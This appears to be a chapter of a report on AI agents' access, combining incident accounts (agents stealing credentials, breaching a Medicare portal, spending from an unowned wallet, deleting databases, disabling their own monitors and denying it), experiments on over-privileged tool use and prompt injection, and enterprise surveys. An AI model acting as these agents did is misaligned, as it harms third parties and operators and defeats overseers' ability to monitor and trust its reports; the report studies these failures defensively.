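| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

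Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Removing the accounts was not enough to cut off access, because agents had stolen the store's signing key on 13 July. The store uses this secret to mark its tokens as genuine, and anyone who has it can make new administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the key in files left over from the earlier activity and used it, without needing an existing account. OpenAI later rebuilt the affected systems and removed the store from that research environment.

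Responders also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, so the companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

The damage was limited because Hugging Face shut the agents out and OpenAI eventually stopped the tests. Chance may also have helped, because a large share of the runs ended early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

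### When the operator had granted internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident later that month. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to see what they could do with the resources of a human attacker, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. It ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

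In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The agent did not have to escape its sandbox, because code-hosting sites let strangers open accounts and propose changes. Many other services are just as open, so nobody could list everything covered by a single "internet access" entry in an access inventory.

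The agents exceeded their task, though AISI's set-up contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But agents also exceeded their task in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. One agent planted instructions for other people's AI coding tools to find, which was an attempted prompt injection.

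AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general network monitoring raised an alert on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. The behavior had started on 25 July, so detection took up to three days, but the response was much faster than OpenAI's in June. AISI's responders also had an easier decision because they had found a malicious change on a real project, which was clearly not part of the exercise.

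People outside AISI prevented the worst outcomes. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". OpenAI stresses that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment.

### A portal and a wallet

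Both incidents took place in tests of hacking skill, but an OpenAI agent also broke into a government website during a routine research task. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency in charge that the agent had made the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password".

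The agent exceeded its task without using any credentials, so checking a list of its credentials would not have revealed the risk. Any agent with an internet connection can reach a website with a flaw like this one, and only the website's owner can fix the flaw. OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed old runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. It emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's security team did not see the email until the following afternoon. The harm may have stayed small because the agent was looking for spending figures. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent read patient records or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

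*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case that did involve somebody else's access. During a test on 26 June, an OpenAI agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided and made a payment from it to complete its task. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned whether it had permission, but decided that the money was "effectively abandoned" because the wallet was public and anyone could have taken the funds. In effect, it treated being able to use the wallet as permission to use it. The testers did not know that the agent could reach a usable wallet, and OpenAI discovered the payment only in September. The company has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should prevent repeats of both cases in those settings.

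### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI reported in October 2026, both from ordinary programming work inside the company. On 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it was working for that it had not done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports this denial.

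OpenAI has not established why either agent did this. The first may have erred by taking a ban on messages too literally, or both may have been evading oversight. Either way, the permissions OpenAI gave them for a coding job also let them change the monitoring. OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

If the programmer in the second case had checked the monitoring system itself, they would have seen that the agent's denial was false. OpenAI did learn of both cases quickly. It published them on 20 October, 17 days after the first, whereas it had taken almost two months to find the Medicare breach.

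### Lost data in everyday use

People outside AI laboratories have mostly reported simpler accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an agent that had SSH access to a user's machine and changed the system until the computer was unusable. The user, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, had deliberately granted the access and asked the agent to find the computer on a home network and connect to it. The agent did so, then exceeded the task by upgrading the operating system.

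In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. In public posts, Lemkin described telling the agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent then deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It made this error with access it had been given because it needed the database to build the application, and Replit did not yet keep a separate copy for development. The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones automatically.

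In a similar loss in April 2026, an agent used a credential that had nothing to do with its task. According to an account published by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, using an API token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database and its backups, which Crane said were gone in nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data.

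PocketOS had created that token to manage internet domain names. Railway gave such tokens no narrower scope, so it also permitted deletions, which Crane did not know. Only checking which operations Railway would accept from the token could have revealed this. Replit's logs and Railway's might look much the same, so an investigator would need a record of each credential's intended task to tell the two losses apart.

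### The theft of Drift's tokens

Outsiders can also use an agent's access without involving the agent. Drift, sold by Salesloft, is a chat agent that talks to visitors on business websites. Many businesses had used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, a service that stores companies' customer records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group investigated a theft of these tokens in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025).

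From 8 to at least 18 August 2025, thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to cloud services, that could give them access to further systems. Google's analysts later counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. That ended the exports, but the stolen data already contained passwords, so Google advised customers to search their records for exposed secrets and replace them. A week later Google told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen, because the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts.

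Drift's customers had approved a connection between two familiar products. Most could not know how well Salesloft protected its copies of the tokens, and many probably did not know which passwords their staff had typed into Salesforce records. A customer could have checked the scope of its own token correctly and still lost data. Salesloft and Salesforce limited the damage by revoking every token centrally, without waiting for each customer to remember that it used Drift.

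### How often such things happen

These cases show that agents have used access in unexpected ways, but not how often they do so. By June 2026, METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived somebody. The count of cases depends on how hard people have looked and what they have chosen to publish. The June 2026 catalogue contained no case of an agent effectively disabling a monitor, but OpenAI reported one four months later.

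OpenAI's own disclosures have the same weakness. Forlini counted 19 cases on the company's disclosure page in mid-October 2026, and the review that found the Medicare breach covered billions of runs. The tiny rate these figures imply is meaningless, because the 19 are only the cases that OpenAI both recognised and disclosed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported a case that the company had kept quiet about for weeks.

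In AISI's incident, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 14%. The true uncertainty is greater because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The rate also differed greatly between models. Agents took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (which included both of that model's actions), and none of the 44 with other models. All the runs were on one challenge, and AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behavior is in other contexts.

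These incidents are probably more common in tests than in ordinary use. The testers had removed safeguards, and many of the agents faced tasks they could not solve by permitted means. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that its production safeguards would have prevented much of the behavior. AISI's 8% figure therefore does not apply to a shop's support agent.

The lack of similar reports from ordinary deployments is weak evidence too. OpenAI and AISI keep full transcripts and employ security teams, yet OpenAI still took months to find some of its cases. A small business whose agent runs under the owner's account may have no record that separates the agent's actions from the owner's. Lemkin and Crane noticed their losses because a database disappeared. If an agent had opened a payroll file it did not need and carried on working, probably nobody would have written about it. Public cases from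 everyday use therefore probably overrepresent deletions relative to intrusions that cause no visible damage.

The detailed reports are more reliable about what happened than about why. OpenAI wrote the main account of its own failure, and METR's remit did not include checking that account. METR's investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that these agents made errors and that it could not rule out that they were deceptive. Server logs and Hugging Face's own findings support the dates and the theft of credentials. Claims about the attacking agents' motives rely more heavily on the transcripts, which nobody has read in full.

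## Experiments on what agents do when given email, a shell and credentials

An incident report describes what one agent did on one occasion. It rarely shows whether a different model or a narrower permission would have prevented the harm, because nobody reran the task with only that change. Researchers who set up their own agents can make such comparisons, and can calculate how often things go wrong because they can also count the runs in which nothing did. Their work in 2026 ranges from two weeks of improvised probing to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing many models.

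### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents run with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, memory and tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord, memory files and an unrestricted shell. Some had administrator rights on their machines, and all could rewrite their own instruction files. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

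In one respect, the researchers gave less access than many private users do. By default, OpenClaw can use every file and credential on the personal computer it runs on, whereas these machines held only what the researchers put there.

Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks talking to the agents, and many of them tried to make the agents misbehave. Most of the researchers did not operate the agent they were talking to. The study documents eleven cases, the last of which took place after the two weeks.

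| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Keeping a secret | Ash disabled its own email client to protect an outsider's secret |
| 2. Requests from outsiders | Agents ran commands and handed over email records |
| 3. Private details in email | Jarvis disclosed an identity number, a bank account and medical details |
| 4. Endless tasks | Ash and Flux exchanged messages for at least nine days |
| 5. Filling the storage | An outsider's large attachments put the email server out of action |
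| 6. Sensitive topics | The model provider's service cut off Quinn's answers about Hong Kong politics |
| 7. Guilt | Ash deleted records and agreed to leave the chat server after a researcher reproached it |
| 8. Impersonation | Ash took an outsider for its operator and deleted its own files |
| 9. Shared skills | Doug taught Mira how to download research papers |
| 10. An outside rulebook | Ash followed rules that an outsider could edit, and removed people from the chat server |
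| 11. A false accusation | Ash emailed an invented accusation to its contacts |

Case 9 was harmless cooperation, and the provider was at fault in case 6. In most of the others, an outsider got an agent to use its operator's access. Case 10 also involved access that no list of credentials would reveal. Ash had saved a link to the online rulebook in its memory file, so anyone who could edit the rulebook could influence an agent with a shell and a mailbox.

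### Working for people who were not the operator

Doug and Mira did most of what outsiders asked. For a researcher who was not their operator, they listed directories, created and transferred files, and disclosed file contents. They generally complied when a request did not look harmful, even if it did not benefit the operator. Doug refused to arrange a meeting between another researcher and the operator, but revealed the operator's private email address in the process.

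Ash gave away more when a researcher who claimed to be running out of time asked it for a list of recent emails. It returned a file of 124 records with senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with that researcher. When the researcher asked for the text of the messages, Ash supplied nine unrelated emails. The researcher had no permission to read the mailbox and did not steal a credential. Like Hardy's compiler, Ash used its own authority to do something the requester was not allowed to do.

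In the third case, the group gave Jarvis the mailbox of an invented operator, with a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details planted in ordinary correspondence. Jarvis refused when a researcher asked directly for the Social Security number, but when the researcher asked for the emails instead, it handed them over with all the details intact.

Jarvis had the same access to the mailbox for both requests, and only the wording differed. An operator who tested it only by asking for the number would have wrongly concluded that it protected private data. A refusal is therefore weak evidence about what an agent will disclose, and it doesn't indicate what the agent can read.

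### Reports of success that the system contradicted

The case most relevant to verification began when a researcher emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash later revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and the researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. Under pressure, it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. It went ahead after the researcher approved this twice, without anyone asking the operator.

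Ash reported that the reset was complete and the secret was gone, but it had deleted only the email set-up on its own machine. The messages were on the servers of the provider, Proton, where the operator logged in and found that the email it was meant to delete was still in the mailbox. The reset left Ash without access to email, and the operator had to reinstall the software by hand. A day later Ash published a post about the episode that included the line "Nuclear options work".

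The error is like deleting a key from an agent's settings and assuming that this revokes it. Ash's operator learned the truth from Proton's own record of the mailbox, which was more reliable than any amount of questioning Ash would have been.

Ash made similar statements elsewhere. After a researcher objected to appearing in a public post, Ash removed researchers' names from its memory files and said the record was gone. The names were still in the current conversation, which the model continued to receive. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then answered the next person who wrote. In another test it declared "Setup Complete!" after starting two background programs that had no instruction to stop.

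Some of these statements were partly true. Ash had deleted the names from its files, and the background programs did work. To confirm a deletion, an operator therefore has to check everywhere the data may be, including the provider's servers, the agent's files and any open conversation. To confirm that a task has ended, the operator has to check what is still running on the machine.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they occur. Their clearest examples come from a single agent running Kimi K2.5, so we can infer little from them about how often Claude would do the same. The OpenAI agent that falsely denied removing its own monitor ran GPT-6 Astra, so the problem is not confined to one model.

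### What the agents refused to do

The study also describes five attempts in which agents resisted, at least in part. One researcher hid hostile instructions in coded text and in an image, then tried to make an agent spread them to other agents. The agent decoded the text, read the image and refused. It also rejected more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands. Another agent refused to forge the sender of an email, even when the researcher presented this as a harmless exercise.

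The agent Jarvis refused to alter a bank account number in stored emails. It shared a disk with the mail server, so the researcher argued that it could edit the messages directly, but Jarvis would use only the email program it had been given. Jarvis behaved well, but the people who set it up had arranged its access poorly, because it could still reach the stored emails and only its own choice protected them.

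Doug and Mira rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their operator's accounts. To check, they relied on a message from the operator's Discord account, which was one of the accounts the impostor had supposedly taken. They reached the right conclusion, but the check would have given the same result if the story had been true.

In the last of these attempts, a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran the same model, so an operator who had tested only Doug would have wrongly expected Mira to refuse. When the two agents later discussed the requests, Doug warned that they looked like manipulation, and Mira said it would stop complying with them.

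Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because the researchers did not record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's operator before one succeeded. The study also provides more evidence about how agents obey people than about how they act on their own initiative, because people prompted most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely pursued goals unprompted, unlike those that attacked Hugging Face in July.

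### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

Agents also have to choose between permissions that their operator has legitimately given them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests this choice in 544 scenarios across eight fields, including healthcare, databases and computing infrastructure. Each scenario gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader ones. Any of the six can complete the task.

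In one scenario, the agent has to change the manager listed for an employee. It can use the normal personnel system, which validates the change and notifies people, or write directly to the employee database and skip those steps. The ordinary tools are sufficient, so a model does not need to choose a powerful one.

The benchmark also makes the ordinary tools fail temporarily, for example with a message that a service is down for maintenance. The agent has five turns to try again or use another tool. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

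Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only five scenarios. In 13 scenarios it turned to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two.

A brief outage can therefore lead an agent to use permissions it would otherwise have left alone. The loss at PocketOS happened in a similar way, when the agent's credential failed to match and it looked for another. An operator who tests an agent only while every service is working will miss this behavior.

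Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, its refusal rate on a separate safety test rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its rate of over-privileged choices also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Changing an employee's manager, for example, is a harmless request, so training a model to recognize harmful requests does not teach it to avoid using excessive privileges to make the change.

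### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

If agents choose badly because they can't tell which tool is more powerful, labels should help. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested this in October 2026 with the same 544 scenarios and eight models. They compared five conditions:

- no extra information;
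- a label on each tool giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a "cost" from 1 to 10;
- an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after an error;
- the labels and the instruction together;
- an irrelevant label of the same form, giving the tool's typical response time.

The privilege labels reduced early use of powerful tools in every model that had much room to improve. The irrelevant labels did not, and for DeepSeek-v3.2 they increased it from 18.6% to 30.7%, so the improvement came from the content of the privilege labels.

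The next table shows results for the five larger models. "Early use" means using a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The last three columns show the share of scenarios that the agent completed without using any powerful tool.

| Model | Early use, no labels | Early use, labels | Completed without, no labels | Completed without, labels | Completed without, labels and instruction |
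|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Labels alone halved Qwen3.5-397B's early use of powerful tools but hardly changed how often it finished without one. In one scenario, the agent without labels tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful tool. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked. Labels mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, while the instruction more often led agents to avoid them. The instruction alone worked slightly better than the combination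 for GPT-5.2, which completed 68.9% of scenarios without a powerful tool, and clearly better for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed 30.0%.

An agent can also make few over-privileged choices because it gave up. Without labels or instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the scenarios by any means. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping is safe, but an operator who needs the work done may respond by granting broader access.

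The experiment also shows how much these rates depend on the set-up. Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% early use for Llama-3.1-8B on the scenarios for which Yang and colleagues had reported 55.9%. In the newer runs, the model often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist. The larger models ranked in the same order in both studies, so the ranking seems more reliable than any single percentage.

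### Written limits and convenient shortcuts

The labels in that experiment were short. Operators often give agents longer documents, called skills, that explain how to do a kind of job and which actions the agent may take. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models keep to such documents when handling email, online shops and files. In 600 requests, a model had to choose the least powerful skill that was sufficient for the task. In another 1,543, it received a skill with written limits and had to choose tools within those limits.

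The models failed to choose a suitable skill in 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, with Claude Opus 4.7 the best and GPT-5.4 the worst. When shown the limits, they failed to choose suitable tools in 45.2% to 66.6% of requests. In most failures they chose too much, and in a few they chose nothing.

Gemini 3 Flash failed in 4.5% of cases when it was fairly clear which tools were needed, but in 97.8% when a broader tool was more convenient because it required less information. Every model failed in at least 75% of the latter cases. The requests were ordinary, and no attacker was involved.

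These rates probably overstate the danger. The benchmark counts a set of tools as over-privileged if it contains anything outside the smallest sufficient set, even an unnecessary tool that is no more powerful than the rest. The models named their tools but did not run them. Li and colleagues also built the requests so that a tempting broader option would usually exist, which an operator can remove by not granting it. Still, the results support Pirch and colleagues' view that written guidance is only a suggestion to a model.

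### How often planted instructions work

Prompt injection tests add an attacker. Researchers place an instruction in an email, file or web page that the agent will read during an ordinary task, then record whether the agent follows it. Attack success rates published in 2026 range from a few percent to more than 90%, largely because test conditions differ so much.

The GrantBox benchmark, which Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) present in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, is close to the upper end. Its agents worked in an isolated environment with ten real tool servers, including ones for email, files, code repositories and cloud computers. Each of four models faced 500 attacks in each of two modes. Attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs on average when agents decided each step as they went, and in 79.1% when they wrote a plan beforehand. Three of the models resisted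 more attacks with a plan, but DeepSeek-v3 resisted slightly fewer. Zhang and colleagues wrote the attacks to sound plausible and added no defenses, so the figures don't reflect any protection that a commercial product might add.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower rates in October. The researchers gave 19 models a shell in an isolated environment and 40 jobs, such as fixing software or organizing files, with instructions planted in the material the agents would handle. Across 26,220 runs without defenses, an AI judge found that each model followed the planted instruction in 19.6% of its runs on average. People who checked the judge's verdicts found that it tended to miss successful attacks, so the true figure may be higher.

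Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 71% to 90% of runs in GrantBox, depending on the mode, but in 26.3% of runs in INFUSE. The success rate therefore depends on the attacks and the surrounding program as well as the model. The lowest rate in INFUSE, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is not evidence of resistance, because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

GPT-5 also completed the user's task in 94.3% of the INFUSE runs that contained an attack. It often carried out the planted instruction as if it were one more step of the task. An operator who checks only that the task is finished would see nothing wrong. Refusals would also give little warning, since no model refused in more than 1% of runs.

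The program around the model can greatly affect whether an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple test program and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models. Only 102 of the 456 attacks (22.4%) worked again. Part of this drop may be chance, because an attack that succeeds once may fail the next time. Even so, the rates from simple test programs probably overstate how easily these particular attacks work on commercial products.

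Newer models have not solved the problem. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), published in November, tested coding agents that control physical equipment, using models of the GPT-6 generation. Instructions planted in emails, suppliers' updates and device output succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. These percentages are consistent with as few as eleven cases per setting, so the differences between models mean little. The results also may not carry over to an office mailbox. But the agents never refused or asked for confirmation, which counts against assuming that a more capable model will be more careful.

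Human attackers have also succeeded against every model in a large public contest. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) invited people to attack 13 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Participants produced more than 8,000 successful attacks, according to Nguyen and colleagues, though this total doesn't measure how often attacks succeeded.

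Comparing models fairly is difficult even when one group tests them all. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan that replays 85 recorded agent sessions with a planted instruction added. The report advises caution in comparing the results because Gray Swan's attacking program was trained against Claude models, so its attacks may work better on some models than others.

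### Harm from ordinary requests across many services

An agent with many connections can also cause harm while carrying out a request made in good faith. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, searched for such cases at Meta using a simulated collection of 30 services and 914 tools. Their program mapped which tools produce something another tool needs, much like the links in a closure calculation, then followed those links to build scenarios in which a chain of permitted steps could end badly. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to a client contact, and the internal report leaves the company although every step was allowed.

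The agent ran through 250 scenarios with each of four models. It caused harm in 7.6% of them with Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% with GLM-5.2. Prompt injection was only one of twelve causes of harm that the program could build into a scenario. These rates don't measure how often everyday requests cause harm, because the program searched for scenarios in which the agent would cause it. With the same tools and search method, the agent caused harm about four times as often with GLM-5.2 as with Claude Opus 4.8, a comparison that incident reports cannot provide.

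### From a test result to a risk for one mailbox

An operator can use such a rate to estimate the chance that an agent follows at least one of several planted instructions. If each instruction has a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, then for an agent that reads n of them this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. GPT-5.4 followed 12.6% of the planted instructions in INFUSE. At that rate, an agent that reads 20 of them has a 93% chance of following at least one.

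In Codex CLI, only 16% of the attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 in the simple program worked again. Multiplying this by the success rate in the simple program gives a rate of about 2%, which lowers the operator's risk of at least one successful attack in 20 attempts to about 33%. This estimate is rough because the 16% comes from only 50 attempts, and because it leaves out attacks that failed in the simple program but would work in Codex CLI.

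None of these experiments measured n for an ordinary mailbox. It may be close to zero for an agent that reads only colleagues' messages, and much higher for one with a public address. It also isn't fixed, because an attacker whose first message fails can send another.

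## Surveys and measurements of what operators know about their agents' access

Researchers who run experiments know what access their agents have because they arranged it, but a company may have dozens of agents that different departments set up at different times, and nobody may have a full list. Surveys and direct measurements both give some idea of how much companies know. Managers describe their own organisations in the surveys, while researchers count permissions, servers or keys in the measurements, usually without knowing whether an agent uses them.

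### Acting without approval

In autumn 2026 Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between a company's systems, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% said AI could now decide and act in cases that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. Although 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

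A manager with a dashboard of agents' connections could honestly claim visibility. Auditing every action is much harder, because it requires complete logs and a way to tell an agent's actions from a person's. The 49% is close to the 52% of companies in Help Net Security's earlier *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* that said they could track and audit all the data that agents used or shared. The 70% is harder to interpret, because a company that lets an agent approve $20 refunds counts the same as one that lets an agent delete databases.

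Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 26% of respondents were also comfortable letting AI grant or revoke permissions without supervision. If they did, the permissions issued to an agent could change without anyone knowing.

The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results without naming a sponsor, but quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy, on them. Depending on the type of AI, 54% to 59% of respondents said their teams' systems could either follow set rules without regular checks or complete an entire process without anyone's approval. Even a spam filter follows set rules without regular checks, and the survey also covered predictive analytics and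 text generators, so its figures are not specific to agents.

In the same survey, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and the same share said that AI projects needed faster authorisation. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of "visibility, control or agent permissions". This is the survey's most relevant result on access, but it combines three different problems.

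Requiring human approval does not guarantee that anyone considers the request carefully. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites Anthropic's March 2026 finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't show how often people approved a bad one. But a company that requires approval for everything may have less human control than its survey answers suggest.

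Survey answers can also change quickly. The news site VentureBeat asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let certain changes reach their live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 75% said yes in July and 56% in August. Some organisations may have changed their plans, but differences in who answered probably explain part of the 19-point fall.

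### Reviewing what agents can access

Syskit, which sells tools for managing permissions in Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 people responsible for governing it at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports that only 43% had completed a thorough permissions review before deploying AI tools on their Microsoft 365 data. The rest had done a partial review or none. This is one of the more reliable survey answers, because a manager is likely to know whether a review took place, although some respondents may have been generous in calling theirs thorough.

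The lack of review matters because these tools can find any file that existing permissions allow. In the same survey, 41% of organisations had document sites open to all staff, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". An employee might never come across such a file, but an AI tool can find it in seconds. The survey also found that 9% of organisations let an agent inherit all the permissions of the person who deployed it.

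Nevertheless, 91% of respondents said they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach, though only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. While 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4% could produce a complete access report for an outside auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. A manager might know the answer and still need time to document it, but a day is a long time in an emergency. OpenAI's agents were reading stored secrets within three hours of the alert on 19 July.

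Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, found a similar mismatch in a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. Cequence Security, which sells protection for APIs and agents, sponsored the survey. The company's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% were confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least privilege their work required. At least 61% of respondents were therefore confident without following that rule. Some of them may rely on later reviews to remove excess access. The technology news site TechInformed reports that 38% gave new agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically.

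Organisations seem less confident when asked about a test that someone else would set. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, 84% of organisations doubted they could pass a compliance audit of their agents' behavior or access controls, according to CIO Influence.

### Listing agents, naming owners and withdrawing access

The Cloud Security Alliance also released three surveys in spring 2026 about agents that companies had lost track of. Token Security, Zenity and Aembit, which all sell security products for agents, each paid the Alliance to run one survey and helped write its questions. The next table combines results from *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent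 from Human Actions* (2026) with those of the EMA survey.

| What respondents said | Share | Sponsor | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| They lack an automated, central inventory of all their agents | 47% | Cequence | 202 |
| They found previously unknown agents in the past year | 82% | Token Security | 418 |
| More than three-quarters of their agents have a defined owner | 15% | Zenity | 445 |
| They cannot clearly tell agents' activity from people's | 68% | Aembit | 228 |
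| They do not know how often they replace agents' credentials | 33% | Aembit | 228 |
| They have a formal process for retiring agents | 21% | Token Security | 418 |
| They can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes | 32% | Cequence | 202 |

The wording changes what some of these figures mean. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, describes the 47% as lacking a "reliable" inventory, but TechInformed says they lack an "automated, centralized" one. By TechInformed's wording, a small company that tracks its five agents in an accurate spreadsheet would fall into the 47%.

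The 82% is ambiguous too. The press release says these organisations "have unknown AI agents" running, but respondents were reporting agents they had already found. A company that has found some may know its agents better than one that has never looked. It is more useful to compare the 82% with the 68% who said they had high confidence in their visibility. Even if everyone who found no unknown agents was confident, at least half of all respondents were confident despite having found unknown agents.

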